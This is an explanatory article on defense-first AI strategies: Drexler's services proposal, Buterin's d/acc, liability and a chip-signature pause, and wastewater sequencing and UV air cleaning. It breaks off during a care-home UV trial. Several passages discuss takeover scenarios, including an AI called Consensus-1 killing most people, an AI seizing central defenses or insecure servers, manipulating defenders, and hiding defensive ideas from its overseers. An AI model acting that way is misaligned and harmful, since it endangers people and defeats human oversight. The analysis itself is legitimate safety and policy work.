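# Using AI for defense first: defensive accelerationism, the entente strategy and AI-enabled cyber defense

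## What did "defense first" mean in the original AI services proposal?

A defense-first strategy is a plan to use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for protection before others can use comparable AI to attack. Its supporters assume that dangerous AI will probably appear somewhere, even if some developers are careful, and they want defenses in place by then. Several such plans existed by 2026. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which means building technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI, then uses it for security and to bring other states into the coalition. AI developers also began giving cyber defenders early access to their strongest models.

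Eric Drexler had already outlined the idea in a more general form in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Most of it is about what advanced AI will look like and whether it will have goals of its own. The defensive proposal is in section 32, which is about four pages long, and he calls it an "abstract sketch".

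### Services and agents

Drexler started from what AI developers do, which is run research projects that produce systems to perform tasks. Much of the older writing on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically every task) instead describes a single machine that has goals and makes and carries out plans. In Drexler's sense, an AI service performs a bounded task for a client, within limits on time and resources, and pursues no long-term goals of its own. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. The categories overlap, since a self-driving car is an agent and driving a passenger home is a service. Drexler's concern was agents with open-ended goals, for which more power is always useful.

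In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler used machine translation to show that a very capable system can have little agency. A good translator of chemistry books has to know chemistry, and a good translator of novels has to know what moves people, so the ideal translation system would know practically everything. Yet it would only take in one string of characters, put out another, and stop. Drexler also deliberately chose a harder case, planning a military campaign. He expected commanders to ask for options, each with its likely effects on the enemy, civilian deaths and damage to international opinion, and to choose among them, because they would not want to give up their power to a system that guesses what they want.

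The same reasoning covers AI research. Services can take over the tasks of designing, tuning and testing neural networks one by one. Progress then speeds up, perhaps enormously, without any system rewriting itself to become more intelligent. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services, a collection that includes the service of developing new services. The collection as a whole has general intelligence, but no individual service needs goals of its own.

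Some alignment researchers (people who work on making an AI system's goals match what its designers intend) doubt that developers can maintain this division. They argue that either the separate pieces are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to recreate the whole alignment problem. In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler partly accepts the premise, writing that any of the pieces may be an arbitrarily capable model. Safety is supposed to come from how the models are arranged. Some propose plans, others criticize them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and deadlines. Whether a very capable model stays within such a role is an empirical question, and much of the defensive proposal depends on the answer.

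### From capable services to a defended world

Drexler argues in section 32 that superintelligent agents with the wrong goals need not be able to take over the world. The argument has four steps:

1. Capabilities at a superintelligent level can exist as services before anyone builds a superintelligent agent.
2. People can apply those services to security, as they can to nearly anything else.
3. They can prepare unopposed and on a huge scale, since a civilization will want to be safe whatever else it wants.
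4. A hostile agent that appears afterwards meets defenses strong enough to constrain it.

If Drexler is right, people could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share their values, even if nobody solves alignment.

Drexler's explanation of why a defense would hold against a superintelligence relies on how the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "superpower" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" with which an AI might come to dominate: intelligence amplification, economic production, technology development, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. An agent has one of these only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. Two agents can therefore never hold the same superpower, because each belongs to the "rest" that the other would have to exceed. Drexler uses "supercapability"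 for ability that is merely enormous by present standards.

Superintelligence brings supercapabilities more or less automatically, but it brings superpowers only if everyone else lags far behind. For example, a system that could break into any 2019 computer network within a minute would have had a hacking superpower in 2019. If engineers had already spent years using equally good systems to find and fix security holes, the same skill would give it very little power. So a lot depends on the order of events, which people can influence.

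Drexler expects any single AI system to exist alongside many others whose combined ability exceeds its own, which would make superpowers rare from the start. But he concedes that automated research could open a wide gap between the leading developer and the next one. Whoever held that lead might come close to having a superpower, whether or not any AI agent went rogue.

The argument has a gap, though, because an attacker does not need to outmatch the whole world if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend. Suppose that defenders need *k* units of resources to stop one unit of attack, and that the attacker controls a share *s* of all resources. The defenders hold out if 1 − *s* > *ks*, which is the same as *s* < 1/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 1, the attacker needs half the world's resources,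 which is roughly Bostrom's superpower. When *k* is 99, one percent is enough. Drexler does not give this formula, but a world that denies superpowers to newcomers is safe only where *k* is small, and his practical measures make most sense as ways of dealing with cases where it might not be.

### The four measures

Drexler would begin with a design contest between a red team, which looks for attacks, and a blue team, which designs protection, with superintelligent-level services working for both. Much of this can happen in simulation, and he would rig the simulations in two directions. The physical assumptions should favor the attackers, so that the blue team cannot win through an optimistic guess about what is possible. The blue team then gets as large an advantage in sheer quantity of resources as it needs to win anyway. In this way the designers learn what it takes to block an attack with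 an ample margin. (In terms of the inequality, they find out how bad *k* can get, and look for designs that bring it down.)

Drexler acknowledges that this is very demanding. A thorough contest would have to come close to what Bostrom calls technological completion, at least in designs. The teams would have to explore nearly every relevant technology that could exist, because they could not prepare for a weapon that none of them had thought of.

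The security services that come out of the contest then have to be in place early, with more computing power and equipment than they should need. Drexler describes this as a strong case of differential technology development, Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A person can favor this approach without believing that anyone can stop the dangerous technology, because the aim is for the protection to arrive first. A research funder, for example, can help by paying for the protection sooner.

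Physical surveillance has to continue for as long as the threat does. Drexler wants enough information to set a reliable upper limit on what any untrustworthy actor could physically do. This limit is a cautious estimate of *s*, which he says should not be excessively cautious, presumably because overestimating what people could do would lead to interference with those who pose no threat.

Physical security measures, the fourth item, stop the threats that surveillance detects before they cause harm. Drexler writes that a crude version might require strong interventions, or stringent limits on the physical resources that actors may hold. He presumes that good design would allow milder measures, chosen partly for how acceptable people find them. That is a large presumption, because the severity of such measures is much of what separates a police state from an ordinary police force.

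Nearly all of this concerns the physical world. Drexler addresses hacking only briefly, pointing to operating systems with mathematically provable security guarantees. None of the four measures deals with social manipulation, which is also on Bostrom's list, so an agent could get around the defenses by winning the trust of the people who run them.

### What Drexler left open

Any state that built such a system would alarm its neighbors. This is the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive preparations look threatening to others and provoke an arms race. Drexler counts it among the leading strategic problems of the present, because so much of what states call defense can also be used to attack (deterrence relies on offensive weapons). He responds by imagining security services that are impartial and "genuinely defensive". In the same sentence he sets aside the "thorny" questions of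 human perceptions, preferences and objectives, though the answers would determine whether a rival government believed the services were impartial.

He acknowledges this omission. He writes that impartial security services raise questions about the whole order they rest on: security policy, physical enforcement, the entrenchment of constitutions, and the coexistence of different legal frameworks. He does not answer these questions or say whose consent the services would need. He also says little about how to get from the present world to the secure one, beyond suggesting that the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might align well enough.

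Drexler's third step depends on being "unopposed". No hostile superintelligence would exist yet to oppose it, but rival governments already exist. Drexler objects to a familiar alternative, in which one AI agent with the right values takes control of the world, because any such attempt, open or stealthy, would be likely to provoke preemptive opposition from powerful actors. This is a good objection, but it seems to apply equally to a worldwide system of surveillance and physical enforcement, unless the powerful actors have agreed to it beforehand. Getting that agreement would be harder than developing the AI.

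### What changed after 2019

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out, and the technology went in a direction he had not foreseen. In 2023 he still thought that the services picture fitted the way people build and use AI. But he had imagined many specialized systems, and large language models had shown that one general system can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. This significantly weakened his argument that general agents would be needlessly complicated to build, though in his view not decisively. He now thought that such agents might be more directly within reach than he had supposed, and that somebody would probably develop them. Language models could also act as dangerous agents if prompted to. Even so, he expected the dominant threat to be misaligned humans, whether irresponsible, power-seeking or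 malicious.

Drexler did not revisit section 32 when he made these revisions, but they affect its argument. If agents are easier to build than he thought, the period in which defenders have capable services and no one has a dangerous agent is shorter, and may not exist at all. And if the main threat is other people, attackers can use much the same services as defenders from the beginning. The first step of the argument then holds only in a weaker form: defenders may still get a head start, but only if they get capable systems sooner or put more resources behind them.

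Some of Drexler's later writing takes up the politics he had set aside. In the essay on open agencies, he holds that safety requires systems that together make catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve. He thinks this doesn't need a world-dominating agent, though it may need a degree of human coordination that is hard to get. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) looks for ways states could give each other limited, verifiable assurances about their military capabilities, which might ease the security dilemma. In the introduction to *AI Prospects*, the series that includes this article, he warns against strategies that assume offensive military advantage. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to this later work, lists economic concentration and the ways a world of very capable AI could fail among the questions he has underexplored.

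### Influence, shared sources and likeness

Most of the later defense-first strategies did not descend from section 32, or at least have not been shown to. The clearest case of influence is a different sort of project, the Open Agency Architecture, which is a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple (who writes as davidad) for AI whose strategies people can inspect and verify. It took its name and many of its high-level ideas from Drexler, according to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the scheme. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad writes that he still considers Safeguarded AI, his later programme at the British research agency ARIA, to be an open agency architecture.

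Buterin doesn't mention Drexler by name in *My techno-optimism* (2023), the essay in which he introduced d/acc. He does recommend the Open Agency Architecture, which links him to Drexler, but he recommends it as a way to keep people involved in an AI's decisions, well after he has made his case for defensive technology. He traces the defensive idea to differential technology development, writing that for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), d/acc is a "re-branding" of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Drexler credits differential technology development to Bostrom. Buterin and Drexler therefore share a source on defense, but nothing in the essay shows that Buterin took the idea from Drexler.

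Bostrom moved in circles that Drexler had helped to create. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, as quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, warned that dangerous self-copying machines could easily prove unstoppable, "at least if we make no preparation". Drexler also founded the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a book chapter on the institute's site, describes the chief purpose of regulation as buying time to build protective systems. This is essentially defense first, applied to nanotechnology instead of AI. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) expanded a talk he had given at a Foresight gathering, according to his note in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. These links show acquaintance and common concerns but don't settle who first had the idea.

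Like section 32, the entente strategy and the programs for cyber defenders involve getting capable AI first, then using it to protect people before attackers catch up. This similarity isn't evidence that they were derived from Drexler's proposal, because anyone who expects AI to help attackers could arrive at the same sequence without reading him.

Drexler's sketch raises three questions that apply to all of these strategies. The first is who controls the AI. Drexler thought that AI development could end up controlled by a few actors or by many, and he did not name an operator in section 32. The second is what right the controllers have to use the AI to constrain everyone else. He asked for impartiality but did not say who would judge it. The third is how much the AI decides for itself. He wanted people to choose among options while services did the bounded work, and he counted on strategy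 unfolding slowly enough for them to choose.

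## What is defensive accelerationism?

Drexler did not say who would operate his defenses. Under Buterin's defensive accelerationism (d/acc), no single party should. Buterin first argued for this in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. About a year later, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) restated the idea more compactly and addressed the objection he found most compelling, that dangerous AI may arrive before the defenses do.

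### Two fears and four meanings

The first essay came out during a dispute over how fast technology should advance. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) wanted all technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible, while others thought AI might kill everyone and wanted to slow it down. Buterin took the danger seriously. In a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 percent, slightly lower than his estimate the year before.

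Buterin is just as afraid that AI will make a permanent dictatorship possible. Emperors of the past could not watch everybody, and they needed soldiers who were willing to obey. AI that interprets surveillance data would let a ruler watch everybody, and robot armies would replace the soldiers. He thought that a board of five people might then control a whole country. He therefore distrusts plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power", including many plans for AI safety. Both camps liked the essay, and Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this was partly because he had taken the fear of a totalitarian world government seriously.

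The "d" in d/acc can stand for defense, decentralization (no single party controls the tool), democracy, or "differential", as in differential technology development. In 2025 Buterin used all four at once in the phrase "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". A technology can easily be defensive or decentralized without being both, and it would then not qualify as d/acc. Examples are a missile shield controlled by one general staff and a freely downloadable recipe for a deadly virus.

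### Mountains and castles

Buterin claims that free societies do best where defense is easy. His main example in *My techno-optimism* is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, voters settle major questions by referendum, and mountains make invasion difficult. The anarchist societies of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, also kept their independence largely because of their mountains. His contrasting example is the open Eurasian steppe. Where attack is easy, he argues, people either fight until the strongest party rules or accept a protector who stays in power permanently.

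These examples are suggestive, but Buterin chose them to fit his argument. North Korea is also mountainous, and its terrain protects the government from outsiders without making anyone inside free. Buterin partly concedes this when he writes that he wants defense like Switzerland's and not like "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle is excellent for defense, but its owner could use it to dominate everyone without one. Easy defense helps freedom only if ordinary people have access to it, so decentralization has to be a separate requirement.

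Buterin's argument about coercion inside a society is stronger. If computers are secure, the police have less reason to spy on people to catch hackers. If vaccines come quickly, governments have less reason to go after those who spread a disease. Buterin also once advised Gitcoin, a program that funds projects of public value around Ethereum, to let donors pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful. Many people hated this, and he concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to respond to bad things than to good ones. Building protection lets them avoid some decisions about what to punish.

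### Four fields of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and then divides each of those in two.

On the large physical scale, he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile defense. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, not blast and radiation, so he values anything that lets people live without long supply lines. He also praises the satellite internet service Starlink for keeping Ukraine connected, which is an odd choice for an advocate of decentralization because one company can switch it off.

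Defense at the small physical scale is biological. Its tools include air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, early detection of new viruses, and vaccines that local facilities can make from open-source instructions.

The two digital fields differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. When a thief empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet, everyone agrees that the thief is the attacker, so Buterin classes protection against such theft as cyber defense. Cyber defense includes secure chips in phones, browsers that keep websites away from a user's files, and zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods of proving a fact without revealing anything else. A passport holder can use such a proof to show that they are a citizen of a country without showing which citizen.

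Buterin uses "information defense" to mean protection in cases where people often disagree about who the attacker is, such as when they accuse each other of spreading falsehoods. His favorite example is Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on X (formerly Twitter) when users across the political spectrum approve of the correction.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technology, doubts that anyone can sort technologies this neatly. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he points out that many states with nuclear weapons call them defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin admits that the categories have blurry edges, but replies that "freedom" does too and is still a useful idea. That is a fair defense of the philosophy, but funders still have to decide case by case. AI that finds software flaws is especially hard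 to classify because it protects users if developers run it before releasing their software, but helps attackers if they get it first.

### Leaving out one part

Buterin explains why he wants all the parts together by describing what happens when somebody leaves one out.

Without its focus on defense, d/acc is a decentralized version of e/acc. Some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Spreading powerful tools widely may prevent one faction from ruling the world, but if those tools favor attackers, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control as everyone's protector. Spreading tools widely also does nothing to stop humans as a whole from losing power to AI.

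Without decentralization, an authority keeps everyone safe by controlling them. Bostrom imagined an extreme version in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He cites Covid, which he says may have come from virus research that several governments funded, and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge as airborne. The origin of the virus is disputed, but the WHO's delay shows that a central authority can be wrong for a long time. Drexler's surveillance and enforcement would also be centralized unless somebody found a way to divide control of them.

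In 2023 Buterin asked his followers on three platforms whether they would prefer one body to have advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or a ten-year delay for all. Depending on the poll, the body was a company, a government or a multinational organization. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen notes that people who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency. The polls are therefore poor evidence about the general public.

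Leaving out acceleration means trying to slow technology down in general. Buterin thinks this would sacrifice a great deal, because technology has done far more good than harm. He also thinks it is unstable, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead unless a totalitarian government prevents it. He accepts that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far but doesn't believe such strategies can work forever. Nielsen is more hopeful, pointing out that people have given up profitable technologies such as asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But giving those up did not put any country at a military disadvantage, so these examples are weak evidence about AI.

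### Protection without trusted guardians

Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Only tools that are much better at protecting than at destroying can do this. A tyrant who owns an air filter, for example, gets clean air but no new way to hurt anybody, so it matters little who has one. A network of cameras, by contrast, can be used to protect people or to oppress them, depending on who runs it.

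Buterin illustrates the idea with a story set in 2042, when a virus worse than Covid appears. People already have filtered air and pocket devices that detect viruses, and the devices get an update for the new one. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out within two months without anyone issuing an order.

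Buterin (2025) calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to "hunt down all the wolves", in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI kills nearly everybody. He adds a reason specific to AI, which is that a powerful AI could take over a central defense system and use it to attack.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, agrees that armor is better where it is available. But in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he compares the problem with murder, which societies deal with by hunting down murderers because protecting everybody with body armor isn't feasible. He would decide case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AI systems are the well-behaved ones. This strategy relies on the assumption Buterin wants to avoid.

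Nielsen has two further doubts. He thinks technology moves power toward the people who make it, even when it is open source. Anyone can rewrite an open-source browser, but almost everyone uses the version they are given. He also worries about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that are trivial to make and could destroy civilization. In the earlier inequality, *k* would be so large that almost any attacker could win. His only remedy is never to discover the recipes, and d/acc has no method for that. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist.

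### Making owners pay

The critics Buterin took most seriously argued that defenses might come too late. Building them all might take half a century, they said, while human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, speeding up good technology would not be enough, and somebody would also have to slow down harmful technology. Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence, so he asked himself what regulation he would support if the risk were high and only about five years remained.

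He worried that rules would go out of date quickly. SB-1047, a failed California bill, covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent one for a reported $6 million. He also worried that rules would miss militaries, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a catastrophe, because governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

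His milder proposal is legal liability, which would let people harmed by AI sue. He would start with users, since they decide what the AI does. This would push companies toward AI that stays under a person's control, because customers would avoid products that might act unpredictably and leave them liable. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that run the models and those that develop them.

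His most original suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. For example, if an AI broke into a company's servers and used them to attack a power grid, the company would owe damages for leaving its servers insecure. Every owner of important computers or laboratories would then have a reason to secure them, without a central inspector deciding how.

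Liability fits d/acc well, but it has limits. A company can lose only what it owns, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it a hundred times over than one that would bankrupt it once. Courts could also punish hospitals for failing to stop an attacker nobody could have stopped. Buterin acknowledges that liability does nothing about militaries and others who are "above the law".

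### A weekly signature for every AI chip

If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He thinks a year of "wartime" effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. That is a guess, but the proposal depends on it, because an extra year or two would help little if people worked no differently than usual.

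The switch would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. The hardware keeps running only if it receives three digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these has no ties to the military.
3. The same signatures work for every device, so nobody can authorize one machine without authorizing all of them.
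4. If any of the bodies withholds its signature, the hardware stops.

In one respect, the switch fits a philosophy that rejects central control better than most regulation does, because the three bodies could not favor an ally or shut down only a rival's machines, and a government would find it hard to exempt its own army. Ordinary people would keep their computers. Buterin also thinks the switch would do developers little harm until someone used it.

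But three institutions would hold a power that no regulator has today. Because all three must sign, any one of them could stop most of the world's AI, or threaten to. Requiring only two signatures would remove this threat, but two institutions could then keep the machines running over the third's objections. Either way, everyone else has to trust the people who run them, and d/acc is supposed to reduce the need for such trust.

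A pause would also stop defenders from using the same hardware to look for software flaws or design vaccines, just when people need to prepare defenses. And the switch would take years to become effective, because machines built without the chip would keep running.

Getting states to agree would be hard too. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, Noah Weinberger pointed out that each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a binding treaty that it sees as a threat. Buterin's remark about cheats also applies here, because a state that makes its own chips could leave out the switch. By July 2025 Buterin favored some form of treaty on the most advanced hardware, but he insisted that it cover militaries, because AI progress by militaries alone might be worse than no treaty.

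The pause is therefore an exception to d/acc, although an unusually even-handed one. Buterin calls both proposals "temporary stopgaps" because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

The same wish for equal treatment is behind his objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits on its AI hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization, and that any limits should apply to everyone equally. In his later reply to *AI 2027* he adds that a dominant power removes everyone else's means of resisting if its AI turns out to be misaligned. (He returned to the question of racing in an essay of November 2026.)

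### Could the second-best AI hold off the best?

Buterin's fullest answer to the objection about timing is his reply to *AI 2027*. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills most people with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin complains that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though doctors in the scenario have cured cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

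Buterin gives a rough calculation for disease. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response in the airways by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others, so this would just about stop measles from spreading. A tenfold cut, the low end of his overall estimate, would not be enough. All of these factors are guesses, and an engineered virus might be worse than measles. Buterin argues that defenses don't have to be perfect, because an AI that is already powerful may not risk an attack that could partly fail.

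He expects software's defenders to win in the end because developers will use AI to find the flaws in their code before they release it. To counter an extremely persuasive AI, he wants each person to have their own AI that runs on their device and warns them of manipulation. He admits that these defenses can work only if Consensus-1 does not control every police force, cannot disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, and has not talked people out of defending themselves.

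Kokotajlo thinks the scenario rules out that kind of help. In the worse ending, nobody learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone, so people have no loyal AI to carry around. Abram Demski added in the same discussion that all the defensive technology would come from AI, and that the best systems would be working together. They could fail to produce a crucial defense, or produce a poor version.

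Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that the company's staff could ask the AI for its fifty best ideas for defense and get a separate list from human experts. If the AI had missed a great idea, the staff would have reason to suspect the AI and could try to correct the fault through training. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on what the omission meant, because an AI that was hiding something would look much like one that had different priorities. When Lukas Finnveden pressed him, he accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and was committed to defense.

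They also disagreed about how far behind a defender could safely be. Kokotajlo thought that six months was probably too much. Davidson thought it was fine, since building physical infrastructure takes years and so would an AI takeover. The answer depends on whether the gap grows, as Buterin had explained to 80,000 Hours. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between first and second place never changes. With faster-than-exponential growth, the ratio increases. Suppose each developer's capability grows at a rate proportional to its square. If one developer starts 10 percent ahead of another, it will be 11 times as capable by the time the other has improved tenfold.

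In 2023 Buterin doubted that many competing AIs would stay in balance. He had watched Ethereum's developers work to cut one program's share of the network from above 70 percent to below 45, and he thought the strongest AI could pull ahead much faster than that. Nielsen agreed, because the winner takes most of the market in many information industries. Yet by 2025 Buterin's defense depended on others roughly keeping up with the leader. He now thinks people can influence the size of the lead by slowing frontier development and spreading access. That is a reasonable aim, but it does not show that the lead will stay small.

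The time available has probably also shrunk. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and writes that his arguments get stronger the later it arrives. In July 2025, he noted that the length of task an AI can complete by itself was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, raised a more practical point in the same discussion. Some people had developed psychosis while talking to chatbots, and he asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. This is a strong objection to anyone who expects defenses to arrive by themselves. Buterin does not expect that. He has said from the start that the profit motive will not choose the right technologies and that people must do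 so deliberately, but this approach requires someone to pay for the defenses.

### Who pays, and what they have built

Nielsen thought the main gap in Buterin's 2023 essay was that it did not explain how to change the market so that defense is profitable. Safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

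*d/acc* gives part of an answer. Besides liability, it proposes "deep funding", a way to divide money among open-source projects that depend on each other. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people are bad at judging a project's value to all humanity. Anyone may enter an AI model that estimates the remaining answers, and the models that agree best with the jurors determine who gets the money. The method can direct funds to obscure but important software, but it doesn't raise them.

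Much of the money Buterin describes came from a large windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, that he received in 2021. It paid for two organizations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. According to *My techno-optimism*, Balvi has funded research on germ-killing ultraviolet light, air filtering, vaccines and early detection of epidemics, and requires every project to be open source. This work began before the name d/acc existed, so it is better evidence of where the idea came from than of what the idea has produced.

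The best-known program to use the name came from Entrepreneur First (EF), a company that helps people find co-founders and start businesses. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced the program, which was for founders of defensive companies and would start in London that September. Matt Clifford, EF's co-founder, had helped organize the first international AI safety summit. Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks. EF could then invest $125,000 for 8 percent of a company and another $125,000 in exchange for shares at a later date. Microsoft gave the group credits for its cloud computing service.

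Clifford's "def/acc" is narrower than Buterin's d/acc. He defines it as building technology that protects people from the biggest threats, and decentralization is not part of the definition. He asks founders, among other things, what tools governments will need against terrorists and other bad actors. He calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" and gives missile defense as an example. Missile defense is a poor example, because the enemy knows that a country able to stop its missiles can attack more safely.

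Clifford now describes the program as something he ran in 2024. He says the companies built at EF are worth over $16 billion in total, but that figure covers EF's whole history, so it doesn't measure what the defensive companies have achieved.

Most other activity under the d/acc name has brought people together or catalogued existing work. Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a one-day d/acc summit in Bangkok in November 2024, with sessions on subjects from biological defense to resilient physical infrastructure. The *d/acc Market Map* (2026) lists systems already in use that fit the principles, whether or not their builders had heard of d/acc.

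The largest recent sum went to related work that isn't labeled defensive accelerationism. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *The DAO relaunches as Ethereum Security Fund with 220 million dollars* (2026), Buterin is one of seven curators of a fund for making Ethereum more secure, financed with unclaimed money from a 2016 hack.

Supporters of d/acc acknowledge that it is short of funding. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Kevin Owocki (2026) appeals for more mapping, vetting and capital under the heading "d/acc Has a Funding Problem". Owocki writes for Gitcoin, so he is a sympathetic critic. Another of his articles, *d/acc Ecosystem*, lists problems that supporters still have to solve, including which technologies count as defensive and how to measure the harm they prevent.

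## Do defensive technologies work against pandemics and false information?

In Buterin's story about 2042, sewage monitoring has already stopped two earlier pandemics, and clean indoor air slows the new virus before anyone puts on a mask. Researchers have tested parts of this scenario, along with Community Notes, Buterin's favorite example of information defense, and the software that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Most of these are harder cases for a defense-first strategy than computer security is. A software company can patch millions of machines overnight, but nobody can upgrade school ventilation that quickly.

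### Finding a new virus in sewage

Infected people shed viruses into the sewers whether or not they see a doctor. Most sewage monitoring uses a test built for one virus, so it cannot find a virus that nobody has described. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software sorts these "reads" by origin. In principle, this can pick up any virus, natural or engineered.

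However, hardly any of the sequencing reads from sewage come from viruses that infect people, because sewage is full of bacteria and most of the viruses in it infect bacteria or plants. The review *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a team that removed solids and bacterial cells first and still got fewer than 0.6 percent of its reads from viruses.

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined wastewater sequencing data from four studies with infection figures for 11 human viruses. They estimated that in a week when 1 percent of people caught Covid, the virus would account for between about 4 in ten billion and about 2 in ten million sequencing reads, depending on the study.

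CASPER, an American network, sequences enough sewage to make such numbers workable. It collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). SecureBio, one of the organizations behind it, puts the total at 1.3 trillion reads, or roughly a billion per sample. At that depth, a sample from the week in question would contain a couple of hundred reads of the virus under the most favorable of the four estimates, and probably none under the least favorable.

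One percent is also rather late for an early warning, since in a city of a million it means 10,000 new infections. Greater sensitivity helps, but less than one might hope, because epidemics grow exponentially. If each infected person infects three others about five days later, cases grow tenfold in about ten days. A system that detects the virus at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent therefore gives about three weeks' more warning, which is valuable if the government has a plan for using that time.

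Laboratories can strengthen the signal by isolating the genes of chosen viruses before sequencing, but this works mostly for viruses they already know. Another approach is to sample travelers, who can quickly spread a new virus around the world. In *New preprint*, McLaren (2026) describes work on airplane sewage but notes that detection can depend less on who is sampled than on how much other microbes obscure the virus.

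### Cleaning the air

An air filter traps the particles that carry a virus. A germicidal lamp damages the virus with ultraviolet light so that it can no longer infect anyone. Conventional lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so engineers enclose them or point them away from people and let the air circulate past. Far-ultraviolet (far-UVC) lamps use a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometers, that penetrates living tissue much less, so they can shine into an occupied room. Nobody needs to know which virus is in the air to use these devices, and people in the room don't have to do anything.

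Ultraviolet light kills airborne viruses very effectively in laboratory tests, but the most informative trial so far of whether it keeps people from falling ill had disappointing results. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, put conventional ultraviolet lamps in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes. Each home had two similar zones. The lamps ran in one zone for six weeks while those in the other stayed off, and after a two-week break the zones swapped. The trial ran for seven of these cycles, over two winters.

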